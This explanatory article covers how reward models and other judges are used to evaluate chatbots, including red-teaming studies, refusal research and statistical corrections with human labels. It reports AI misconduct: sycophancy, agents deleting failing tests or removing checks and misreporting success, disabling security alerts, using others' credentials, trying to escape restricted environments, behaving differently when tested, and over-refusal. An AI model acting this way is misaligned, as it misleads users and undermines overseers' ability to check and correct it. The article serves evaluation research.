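Before release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

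The trial measured thumbs ratings, people's choices between answers, and how much they used the model. Training had already rewarded the model for getting a thumbs-up, so a good trial result was likely whether the answers had become more useful or only more agreeable. The expert testers instead checked whether the model behaved as OpenAI's written principles required, which is probably why they noticed a problem.

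OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its training methods to steer the model away from flattery.

### Would a separately trained reward model help?

A reward model is a poor test of a chatbot trained on its scores. The same is true, to a lesser extent, if the two were trained on the same preference data, even if the chatbot wasn't trained on those scores. An obvious solution is to test with a second reward model that wasn't used in training.

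Adding other judges helps with the many mistakes that only the first model makes. Five of the ten models in Christian and colleagues' study ranked "unconditional love" as the greatest item on EloEverything, but one chose "sports bra" and another chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A chatbot that had learned to praise sports bras would gain little from the other models. Similarly, a chatbot that had padded its answers to please the older model in Fein and colleagues' test would lose points with several of the newer ones.

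A second reward model is much less useful against mistakes that reward models share. Fein and colleagues' five models came from three developers, and all preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged one. The ten models in the token study had an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.55 with one another but only 0.29 with EloEverything's visitors. Ignoring ties, two models would order about 78% of item pairs the same way, and a model and the visitors would agree on about 65%. Some of the models' extra agreement may come from judging the same text without pictures, but some is probably shared error.

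Accuracy alone doesn't show how well a second reward model can catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose two reward models judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers and each gets 800 right. If their mistakes are independent, the second will be wrong on about 40 of the 200 pairs that the first got wrong, and catch the other 160 or so. If they share many mistakes, the second might be wrong on 120 of those 200 and on 80 of the other 800. Its accuracy is still 80%, but it catches only 80 mistakes. Training against the first model pushes a chatbot towards the kind of answer that model gets wrong, so the second model's accuracy on those 200 pairs matters more than its overall accuracy.

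A tester can measure how far a second reward model shares the training reward model's errors by having experts label a few hundred pairs of answers, picking out the pairs that the training model got wrong, and checking how often the second model gets them right. Some pairs should come from late in the chatbot's training, because earlier answers may not contain the tricks it has learned. If the second model does little better than chance on the pairs the training model got wrong, it adds almost nothing as a check.

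A second reward model's base model and training data affect how many mistakes it shares with the first. Using a different base model removes some inherited preferences, but Bharadwaj and colleagues note that the Skywork data underlies many of the best open reward models, so two of them can have different developers and base models and still have learned from the same votes. Collecting new votes avoids that overlap, but if the new voters are ordinary users who like confident answers, as ARGO's results suggest many do, the second model will learn the same preference.

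It would be safer to use a second judge based on something other than general preference, such as expert labels or checked facts. Someone should still read a sample of the highest-scoring answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, two capable LLM judges gave high marks to a chatbot that was refusing to write essays, and the researchers discovered this by reading its answers.

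## Reward models as judges in safety tests

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran an early safety test that used a reward model as a judge. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to make chatbots say offensive or harmful things, a practice researchers call red teaming. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts, and a reward model trained on judgements of harm scored the chatbots' replies.

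After each message, the attacker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues let the attackers decide what "harmful" meant. They trained a "harmlessness preference model" on the attackers' picks between replies from one chatbot, whose only safeguard was a set of example conversations in its prompt. The model learned to predict which reply the attackers had found less harmful, so a lower score means a more harmful reply.

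The model also learned from separate votes on helpfulness, because a chatbot can be harmless by refusing to help. Ganguli and colleagues report that adding these votes didn't make the model worse at predicting harm. But it makes the score harder to interpret, since a low score could partly reflect an unhelpful reply.

### Scoring a whole conversation

The preference model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, so a conversation with four replies got four scores. Averaging these scores can hide a harmful reply. If they were 1.9, 1.6, −2.1 and 1.8, the average would be 0.8, even though the third reply may have given the attacker instructions for hurting someone, which later replies couldn't take back. The minimum, −2.1, would show that one reply scored badly. Ganguli and colleagues tried both the average and the minimum and got similar results. They reported the minimum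 as a lower bound on how harmless the chatbot had been.

The lowest score might not belong to the worst reply, because each reply follows a different conversation and the scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ between conversations. It might belong to a harmless reply to an ugly question.

At the end of each conversation, attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Attacks with higher ratings tended to have lower minimum scores, but scores varied widely among attacks with the same rating. The ratings were also uncertain. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, agreement among them and the original attacker was only 0.32 (Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted each rating only as success or failure. Some attacks also required expertise to judge. For example, a crowdworker who asks for instructions for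 making methamphetamine may not know whether they would work.

Ganguli and colleagues therefore reported both measures. Chatbots trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, according to the preference model's scores, but the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The training had rewarded these chatbots for high scores from the same preference model, so some of the apparent improvement may be over-optimisation.

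Another group of chatbots used best-of-N. They produced 16 replies, and the attacker saw only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. The attackers also found these chatbots the hardest to attack, so that result doesn't rest on the preference model alone. However, Ganguli and colleagues noticed that these chatbots tended to avoid harm by being evasive.

### A separate score for harm

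An evasive chatbot does well on a harm score and badly on a helpfulness score, and combining the two into one number can hide either result. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks is less harmful.

The table adds a third answer to the same question, with invented scores for all three. A higher harm score means a more harmful answer.

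| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Helpfulness minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed plan | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A refusal with a legal warning | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| An account of how psychologists study serial killers | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |

The plan ties for first place on the combined score. If harm counts double, the totals become −1, 3 and 3.5, and the plan comes last. In an ordinary reward model, this weight depends on how voters happened to balance the two qualities, and nobody chooses it openly.

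Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of answers on each quality. Agreement between workers was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they made one overall choice. Workers apparently found the separate questions easier to answer consistently, although agreement was still modest.

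An ordinary reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A second network, the **cost model**, learned from the harm rankings and the safety labels:

loss = −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)) − log σ(s₁ × C(worse)) − log σ(s₂ × C(better))

Here C is the cost, "worse" is the more harmful answer, and s₁ and s₂ are the labels for the two answers, +1 for harmful and −1 for safe. The first term is the usual preference loss. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

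Suppose both answers in a pair are harmful, and the cost model gives the worse one −1 and the other −3. The order is right, so the first term is only 0.13, but both costs are negative, which wrongly classifies the answers as safe, and the total loss is 4.49. Adding 4 to both costs gives 3 and 1, which leaves the first term unchanged but reduces the total to 0.49. The labels therefore fix the constant that pairwise training does not determine, and zero becomes the cutoff between safe and harmful answers for every prompt.

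A pass mark is useful only if the model applying it is accurate. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on data from three rounds of work. It ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly and, with zero as the pass mark, classified 85.8% of answers correctly as harmful or harmless. That may be adequate when about half the answers are harmful, as with their original chatbot, which gave harmful answers to 53.1% of test prompts according to human labels. It may not be adequate after three rounds of safety training, when the figure was 2.45%.

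At such a low rate, most of the cost model's warnings could be false. If it were right on 85.8% of harmful answers and 85.8% of safe ones, 1,000 answers from the final chatbot would produce about 21 correct warnings and 138 false ones. A tester who counted warnings would report a harm rate of 16%. The error rates on these particular answers may differ, but false warnings make up a larger share of the total as chatbots get safer. The tester could correct the estimate by checking a sample of answers that scored above and below zero.

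Average cost has the opposite problem, because it can hide harmful answers. If 90 answers have a cost of −2 and ten have a cost of 5, the average is −1.3 even though one answer in ten is harmful. Safe RLHF trains a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which builds on Safe RLHF, points out that the earlier method gives no formal guarantee that the finished chatbot meets the limit.

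Separate labels also seem to improve training. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a chatbot trained with separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences did better on both than one trained with a single preference covering both. The main benefit for testing is that testers can see whether a chatbot became safer by improving its answers or by giving fewer of them.

### How people react to refusals

Refusals are the clearest case in which helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants rate eight answers each, 3,840 in all. The answers used five strategies:

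- a direct refusal ("I can't answer that")
- a refusal with an explanation
- redirection, which declines but offers related, safer information
- partial compliance
- full compliance

Every question came with a motive for the participant to imagine. In one case, the participant asked which documents are needed to verify someone's identity, either as a notary preparing for a signing or as an identity thief. In half the design, participants imagining harmless motives received full answers, and those imagining harmful motives received some form of refusal. The other half reversed this.

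The table shows how average ratings differed from those for full compliance, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Strategy | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

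Participants liked full answers best and partial compliance second. Partial compliance reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Participants' motives made almost no difference to most ratings once the researchers accounted for how well the answer had matched expectations.

Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons, even though Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that only appears cooperative and doesn't admit to withholding anything. These ratings measure whether an answer feels transparent, so a policy that requires honesty about withheld information would need a different check.

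Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones. Their regression can't separate the effects of the motive, the strategy and whether the strategy suited the motive, because the first two completely determine the third, but its predicted averages can still be compared. Compared with a full answer to a harmless request, predicted satisfaction with a direct refusal was about 3.9 points lower for people with harmless motives and 3.3 points lower for people with harmful ones. For partial compliance, it was about 1.6 points lower in both groups.

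The participants were acting out assigned motives, and the researchers had screened every answer to make sure it contained nothing harmful. The study therefore shows how people react to refusals of fairly innocent questions, but not whether they would approve of a chatbot that gave useful help to a real identity thief.

### How reward models score the same strategies

Zheng and colleagues then had six judges score the five strategies. They call all six reward models, but one was GPT-4o, prompted to grade answers from −3 to 3. The other five came from the RewardBench leaderboard and included two Skywork models. The researchers standardised each model's scores because different reward models use different scales.

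The judges scored answers to two sets of questions. One had 45 questions that looked harmless without a stated motive, and the other had 440 that looked harmful but could be innocent in context. For each question, the judges saw no motive, a harmless one or a harmful one.

Most of the judges' rankings depended strongly on the motive. On harmless-looking questions, they favoured full or partial compliance when the motive was harmless, and direct or explained refusals when it was harmful. This is encouraging for safety testing, since the right answer to a question can depend on the motive behind it. But the judges disagreed on harmful-looking questions. Two reward models, QRM-Gemma and a Tulu model, ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. A team could therefore make a chatbot look safer or less safe by choosing a different reward model.

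The reward models often ranked partial compliance last among the four refusal strategies, although people liked it best. When the motive was harmful, several reward models gave their top rank to direct refusals, which people liked least. The nine chatbots in the study rarely used partial compliance, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that training with reward models may be the reason. That is plausible, but the study didn't train any chatbots to test it.

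The low scores don't necessarily mean the reward models were wrong. In the cleaning example, answer B complies only partially and deserves a lower score than C because it withholds a list that could keep the user safe. If someone wanted to gas a neighbour, general safety advice might be a reasonable answer, but so might a direct refusal.

### Refusals on Arena

People on Arena, who write their own prompts, also dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a classifier to find refusals in nearly 50,000 comparisons. It separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, from technical ones, such as "I don't have access to real-time data". Ethical refusals won much less often than technical refusals or ordinary answers. The penalty was smaller when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was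 detailed and fitted the request.

A second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), gave the same kind of comparisons to two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The last two columns leave out ties.

| Judge | Ordinary answers, share of wins | Ethical refusals, share of wins | Ethical refusals, without ties | Technical refusals, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 36% | 8% | 14% | 26% |
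| GPT-4o | 46% | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50% | 27% | 32% | 27% |

The rise from 8% to 31% exaggerates the difference between users and GPT-4o, because GPT-4o declared far fewer ties and so gave every kind of answer more wins. Excluding ties, ethical refusals still won almost three times as often with GPT-4o as with users. The gap for technical refusals was small.

The pattern held when Pasch controlled for answer length, the similarity between prompt and answer, and the type of the opposing answer. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 23 when Llama did and 12 when GPT-4o did. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

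Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests that safety training made the judges favor refusals, but couldn't test that explanation without access to the judges' training. The study also didn't establish whether the judges or the users were right. Some users may have voted against a refusal because the other chatbot gave them something it shouldn't have. Both judges were general language models, so the figures don't show how a reward model that gives a single score would rate the same refusals.

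### What people like and what a policy requires

User reactions can mislead even when the question has nothing to do with safety. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones and least satisfied with refusals. A chatbot could therefore raise user satisfaction by inventing answers instead of refusing. Explaining an occasional refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91.

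Users' behavior after a refusal is also hard to interpret. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured whether people sent another message after a refusal. Chatbots choose words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Comparing such conversations estimates the refusal's effect without an experiment on risky prompts. The estimate is valid if nothing else about the prompts affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues.

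Kireyev obtained precise enough estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. Most of the models are now old, and the largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023.

A company that sells a chatbot wants users to stay, but in a safety test, whether a user's departure is bad depends on the reason. If someone who wanted to poison a relative gives up after a refusal, that is a success. For GPT-3.5, refusals were estimated to make people more likely to continue, though the estimate was too uncertain to be sure that the effect was real. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who tried the refused request again, which does not suggest that they were happy with the answer.

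A written policy avoids these difficulties by specifying in advance which requests a chatbot should refuse. In a hypothetical test, the policy requires the chatbot to refuse 500 requests and fully answer another 500 that only sound dangerous.

| Chatbot | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98% | 20% | 10 | 100 |
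| Y | 94% | 3% | 30 | 15 |

Users would probably prefer Y, which makes 45 mistakes to X's 110, but a judge with a moderation bias might prefer X. The choice should depend on what the mistakes were. Y may well be the better chatbot if its extra 20 answers were rude jokes, but not if they were working instructions for nerve gas, because no amount of user satisfaction would make up for those.

A single score for all 1,000 requests would hide this choice, so the two groups need separate scores. The safety part of RewardBench 2 covers only the first group. Partial compliance needs its own rule, because it might be acceptable for some harmful requests but would be a mistake for the cleaning question.

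*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses a similar division in training. For harmful prompts, a moderation classifier scores how harmful the answer is. For harmless prompts, the answer's score is the average of those given by a Skywork reward model and an LLM judge. The classifier alone would give an answer that simply refuses the cleaning question a nearly perfect score, because the refusal contains nothing harmful. The reward model and the LLM judge should score it low because it's useless.

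### What the final answer leaves out

These methods all judge text, but AI agents also take actions. For example, an agent asked to fix a program so that all its tests pass might delete the one failing test and report that every remaining test passes. That report could be polite, clear and literally true, so a reward model that reads only the request and the report might score it highly. OpenAI has seen similar behaviour in its own models. Some removed checks that were blocking their progress, and others made up replacement records without telling the user.

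One remedy is to score every step and report the worst score, as Ganguli and colleagues did with conversations. Most of their conversations had four turns or fewer, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 87% of harmless runs of 200 steps. A stricter threshold for flagging reduces false alarms but misses more real problems.

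Some harm also depends on a combination of steps. Reading a customer file and sending an email may both be part of the job, but emailing the file to a stranger is a leak. To detect the leak, the judge needs to see the whole log and know what the agent was permitted to do. *OSReward* found that even judges that read the record of a run make many mistakes.

Checks of the agent's log and the system's final state don't rely on the agent's report. This matters because a model can mislead any judge who sees only its output, as Liu and colleagues' chatbot did when it cited invented policies.

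A model's reasoning may also contain harmful content that its answer doesn't. *Addressing Over-Refusal* measured the harmfulness of both for four reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The reasoning mostly stayed safe, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to become more harmful too. But the paper then trained a model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning before giving a safe answer, so a judge that read only the answer would see a normal refusal. Whether the reasoning counts as a safety problem depends on who can read it and whether an attacker can stop the model before it reaches the safe answer.

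Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI found that models that often responded to what they thought a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A test can therefore make a model look worse than it is. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them. A more accurate judge cannot correct the difference between test and real use, because the model's answers themselves have changed.

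### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI describes three kinds of evidence it uses to measure alignment, meaning how far its models behave as intended. The first is fixed tests for known failures. The system cards for GPT-6.2, the safety reports that accompany the model, cover agents that get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Newer models are better at noticing artificial details, so they may not find a test realistic even if earlier models did.

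The second source of evidence is behaviour during training and real work inside OpenAI. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. A list of test questions would be unlikely to include that misunderstanding. Evidence from real work is also limited, because monitors can miss failures, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and OpenAI's researchers use models differently from other people.

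OpenAI also removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue each one from the same point. For agents, another language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. This makes comparisons fairer, although mistakes in the imitation can reveal that the situation isn't real.

**Auditor agents** provide the third kind of evidence. They look for ways to make a model misbehave. They change the task or its surroundings, then adapt their next attempt to what the model did. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers did much the same, but auditor agents can test a model's actions as well as its replies. They have found models using other people's credentials and trying to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data. OpenAI checks such findings and, if its existing tests missed the problem, turns them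 into fixed tests.

The account doesn't mention reward-model scores as safety evidence, but it also doesn't describe every grader behind the tests and warnings, so one of them could still be a reward model. Of the methods OpenAI describes, the shared conversations would suit a reward model best, because every model answers the same prompt. This would work only if whatever matters for safety appears in the text.

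## Combining reward-model scores with human labels and rubrics

A reward model can score 100,000 answers for less than $100, but its average score may be wrong by an unknown amount. Expert labels are more trustworthy but cost far more. A team can use a few labels to correct the scores, use the scores to choose which answers people should label, or send experts the answers on which its judges disagree.

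### Correcting scores with a small human sample

Suppose a team wants to know how often people prefer the new version of a chatbot to the old one. Both versions answer the same 100,000 prompts, and the team can afford 400 human labels.

1. The reward model scores both answers to every prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns each difference into a probability that people prefer the new answer. The average is 68%.
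2. People judge 400 pairs chosen at random and prefer the new answer in 63% of them.
3. On those 400 pairs, the reward model's average is 70%, which is 7 points too high.
4. The team subtracts 7 points from 68% and reports 61%.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With N answers in all and n labelled ones, the formula is

estimate = (1/N) Σ score + (1/n) Σ (human label − score)

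The result is lower than the human figure of 63% because the labelled pairs had slightly higher scores than the rest. The new chatbot probably did a little better on them than it usually does.

Inaccurate scores can add more noise than they remove. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the scores a weight, w:

estimate = mean label + w × (mean score of all answers − mean score of labelled answers)

A weight of 0 removes the scores from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the previous formula. When N is much larger than n, the best weight is roughly how much the label rises, on average, when the score rises by 1. An older technique called control variates makes the same correction.

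With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

Here σ² is the variance of the labels, and ρ is the correlation between labels and scores. If ρ is 0.6 and N is much larger than n, the part in square brackets is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The 400 labels then give the same precision as 400/0.64 = 625 labels would without the scores, and the margin of error in the example falls from 4.7 points to 3.8. If the team had only 1,000 pairs in all, the 400 labels would be equivalent to about 510. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, for large N, using the scores reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about ρ².

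The score doesn't have to come from a reward model. A rubric total works too, provided every answer has one.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions. The labelled answers must come from the same population as the rest, which random selection ensures. If raters skip the answers they find hardest, both the corrected estimate and the plain human average will be biased. The reward model also must not have been trained on the labels used for the correction. Otherwise its mistakes on those answers will look smaller than its mistakes elsewhere, and the error bars will be too narrow.

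If the tested chatbot was trained on the reward model's scores, nearly all its answers may score highly. The correction still removes the average error, but scores that hardly vary do little to reduce the number of human labels needed.

Errors in the human labels remain, because the method estimates what the same kind of raters would say about all the answers. If most of them would choose answer D over answer C, the corrected estimate will favour D too.

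### How many labels the correction saves

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured the savings using votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. They calculated ρ² for each pair of chatbots with at least 100 votes and averaged the results. They also fine-tuned two of the reward models on existing votes, each time excluding votes on the chatbot being tested. The last column applies the Arena savings to a sample of 400 labels.

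| Judge | Labels saved, Arena | Labels saved, MT-Bench | 400 Arena labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 436 |
| GRM, 2B | 10.6% | 5.7% | 447 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 12.2% | 9.6% | 456 |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% | 456 |
| GRM, 2B, with further training | 17.1% | 10.9% | 483 |
| Skywork, 8B, with further training | 24.8% | 12.6% | 532 |

In repeated simulations, the savings closely matched these predictions. The corrected win rates had almost no bias, but the Skywork model used alone gave large errors, even after further training.

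None of the judges came near a correlation of 0.6. The 12.2% saving corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, and the best result to about 0.5. These judges are now old, so current ones may do better, but individual votes are hard for any judge to predict.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had already found this limit in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They used automatic metrics such as ROUGE in the same way and saved only 7% to 13% of the cost. When people rated the overall quality of summaries, about half the variation in ratings came from raters disagreeing about the same summary, so even a perfect prediction of each summary's average rating would only halve the number of labels needed. Measuring how much people edited a summary to improve it gave more consistent results than asking for a rating, but cost about $0.40 per summary instead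 of $0.15.

These corrections are also limited when the tested chatbot is very good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is right no more often than the chatbot it judges, no correction of this kind can more than double the value of randomly chosen labels. The limit may not apply when checking an answer is much easier than writing one.

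Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can agree with experts very often without reducing the number of expert labels needed. Suppose 95% of answers are safe, and a judge calls a random 95% of answers safe. It will agree with experts on 90.5% of answers, but its verdicts contain no information about which ones are unsafe. In their experiments, probabilities saved more labels than yes-or-no verdicts, so it makes sense to use a reward model's probabilities without rounding them to yes or no.

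The relevant correlation for comparing two systems is between differences in score and differences in human rating. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this correlation to rank automatic metrics by the share of labels they save. On six machine-translation datasets, testing both systems on the same texts was generally more efficient than testing them on different ones. Even a metric that tends to score better translations lower can save labels, because its scores get a negative weight.

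Other recent work changes which scores or votes go into the estimate. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 label about 55,000 comparisons, and its labels matched people's on 68.34% of them. The method uses a classifier to find the comparisons where GPT-5.2 and people are likely to agree. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) deals with rankings in which earlier votes influence which chatbots people compare next, whereas most earlier methods assume no such influence.

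### Finding rare failures

The correction saves a much smaller share of labels when failures are rare. Under Chen and colleagues' formulas, Dai and colleagues' cost model would save about 51% of the labels for their original chatbot, which gave harmful answers about half the time. It would save only about 9% for the final version, which gave harmful answers 2.45% of the time. Both estimates assume that the cost model is equally accurate on harmful and safe answers.

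At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 400 answers contains 0.4 failures on average and has a 67% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

A team can find more failures by labelling low-scored answers more often. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful, and 80 of those are among the 2,000 with the lowest scores. A random sample of 2,000 answers would contain only about 2 harmful ones.

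1. The team labels 200 of the 2,000 low-scored answers, so each has a 1 in 10 chance of selection.
2. It labels 200 of the other 98,000, so each of those has a 1 in 490 chance.
3. It counts each low-scored failure as 10 failures and each of the others as 490.

On average, the low-scored sample contains eight failures, 20 times as many as a random sample of 400 would. Without the weights, eight failures among 400 labels would give an estimated failure rate of 2%. Applying the weights gives an estimate of 80 failures, or 0.08% of all answers, which is close to the true rate.

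The other 20 failures are spread among the 98,000 higher-scored answers, and the team has about a 4% chance of finding one. If it does, that failure adds 490 to the estimate. The method is right on average over many tests, but the estimate from one test will usually be somewhat too low and occasionally far too high.

This design is better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare. If all 200 labeled higher-scored answers are harmless, the failure rate among the unlabeled ones could still be about 1.5%. A team that cares more about estimating the rate could label 90 low-scored answers and 310 others. In this example, that would give a more precise estimate but find only three or four failures.

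Reward-model scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which can also put harmless answers in the low-scored group. Subtracting the old chatbot's score on the same prompt removes the constant, but it can hide a failure that both versions share.

The method becomes unreliable if the reward model gives harmful answers high scores, which could easily happen with friendly, confident answers like D. If only ten of the 100 failures are in the low-scored group, the team will find one of them on average and will have an 83% chance of finding none of the other 90. Its estimate will then usually be about 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. If the team labels only low-scored answers, weighting cannot correct the estimate.

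*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem with methods that make a language model produce failures more often. If the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's failures, the weights can become so large that the estimate is useless, even though the method finds more failures overall. For score-guided sampling, one remedy is to also select answers for labelling by other criteria, such as failing a rubric line or mentioning particular chemicals.

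Sampling can also be made more efficient before anyone labels an answer. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) obtained reliable estimates for most requests from 1,000 samples instead of 10,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, devote more of their sampling to half-written answers that look likely to end in failure. But a judge still has to recognise the failure, and sampling D more often won't help a reward model that misses it.

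### Sending disagreements to experts

Disagreements between judges can show a team where expert time would be most useful. The table shows the results of applying a reward model, a rubric and a reference list to the four answers in the cleaning example. The preference scores are invented. The rubric is the earlier one without its line about calling a dangerous mixture safe, and the reference is a poison-control centre's list.

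| Answer | Preference score | Rubric total, out of 7 | Reference list | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refusal) | −1.8 | 0 | Nothing to check | Harmless but useless |
| B (vague warning) | 0.3 | 2 | Nothing to check | Partial compliance |
| C (correct list) | 1.6 | 6 | Agrees | Probably a good answer |
| D (friendly, with the vinegar mistake) | 2.1 | 7 | Contradicts | A dangerous mistake that two judges missed |

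A check for false statements would pass Answer A, but the reward model and the rubric mark it down. This suggests that the answer is a needless refusal, and the reviewer should ask whether the policy requires a refusal. If the reward model had scored A above C, it might have a bias towards refusals.

Answer B also contains nothing false, but it gets a middling score and few rubric points. A chemistry expert can't settle this case alone, because the policy must specify whether partial compliance is acceptable.

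**Answer C** does well with every judge, so it would normally need no review. If it had failed only the reference check, the list of reference answers might be too narrow. In Chaganty and colleagues' question-answering data, 56% of the different answers were correct but had a word-overlap score below 0.5.

The reference can also be wrong. One question in the same data was about when in pregnancy a woman can feel the fetus move. The reference answer was 37 to 41 weeks, which is around the time of birth, and an incorrect answer that repeated it got a perfect overlap score.

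Answer D is the most urgent case because it has the highest preference score and rubric total but contradicts the list. A chemist would confirm that the list is right and fail the answer. The team should then restore the missing rubric line, which would cut D's total to −1. The reward model would then be the only judge that rates D highly, so the team should test whether it also gives high scores to other warm or confident answers that contain mistakes.

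Reviewers should give their verdicts before seeing the scores, so the scores don't influence them. They should also review some answers that the judges agree on.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows that language models acting as judges can all agree and still be wrong. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, their majority verdict was right 63.1% of the time.

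Reviewing every disagreement would have covered about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but it would have required reading two thirds of the items and still missed 29 mistakes on which all the models agreed. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided people, so ordinary answers may need less review. The figures may also differ for a reward model, a rubric and a reference list, which judge in different ways.

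Reviewing only the answers on which judges disagree can distort the overall pass rate, because it leaves mistakes in the undisputed verdicts. To estimate the pass rate, a team can have experts label a random sample of the undisputed answers and weight the results to represent all of them.

### Why averaging judges has limits

Averaging the judges would be cheaper than paying experts, but it would hide the contradiction that would have alerted an expert. In the example, the reward model and the rubric both rate D above C, so a majority vote picks D by two to one.

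Like a second reward model, an extra judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the others. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with

k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, and to one if their errors are perfectly correlated. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

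| Task | Nine judges, majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relations between sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel beat the best judge by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. On the other tasks, the best judge was clearly ahead, although a team would need correct labels to identify it. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much. The stable ones recovered at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the result expected from independent judges.

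Choosing judge models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

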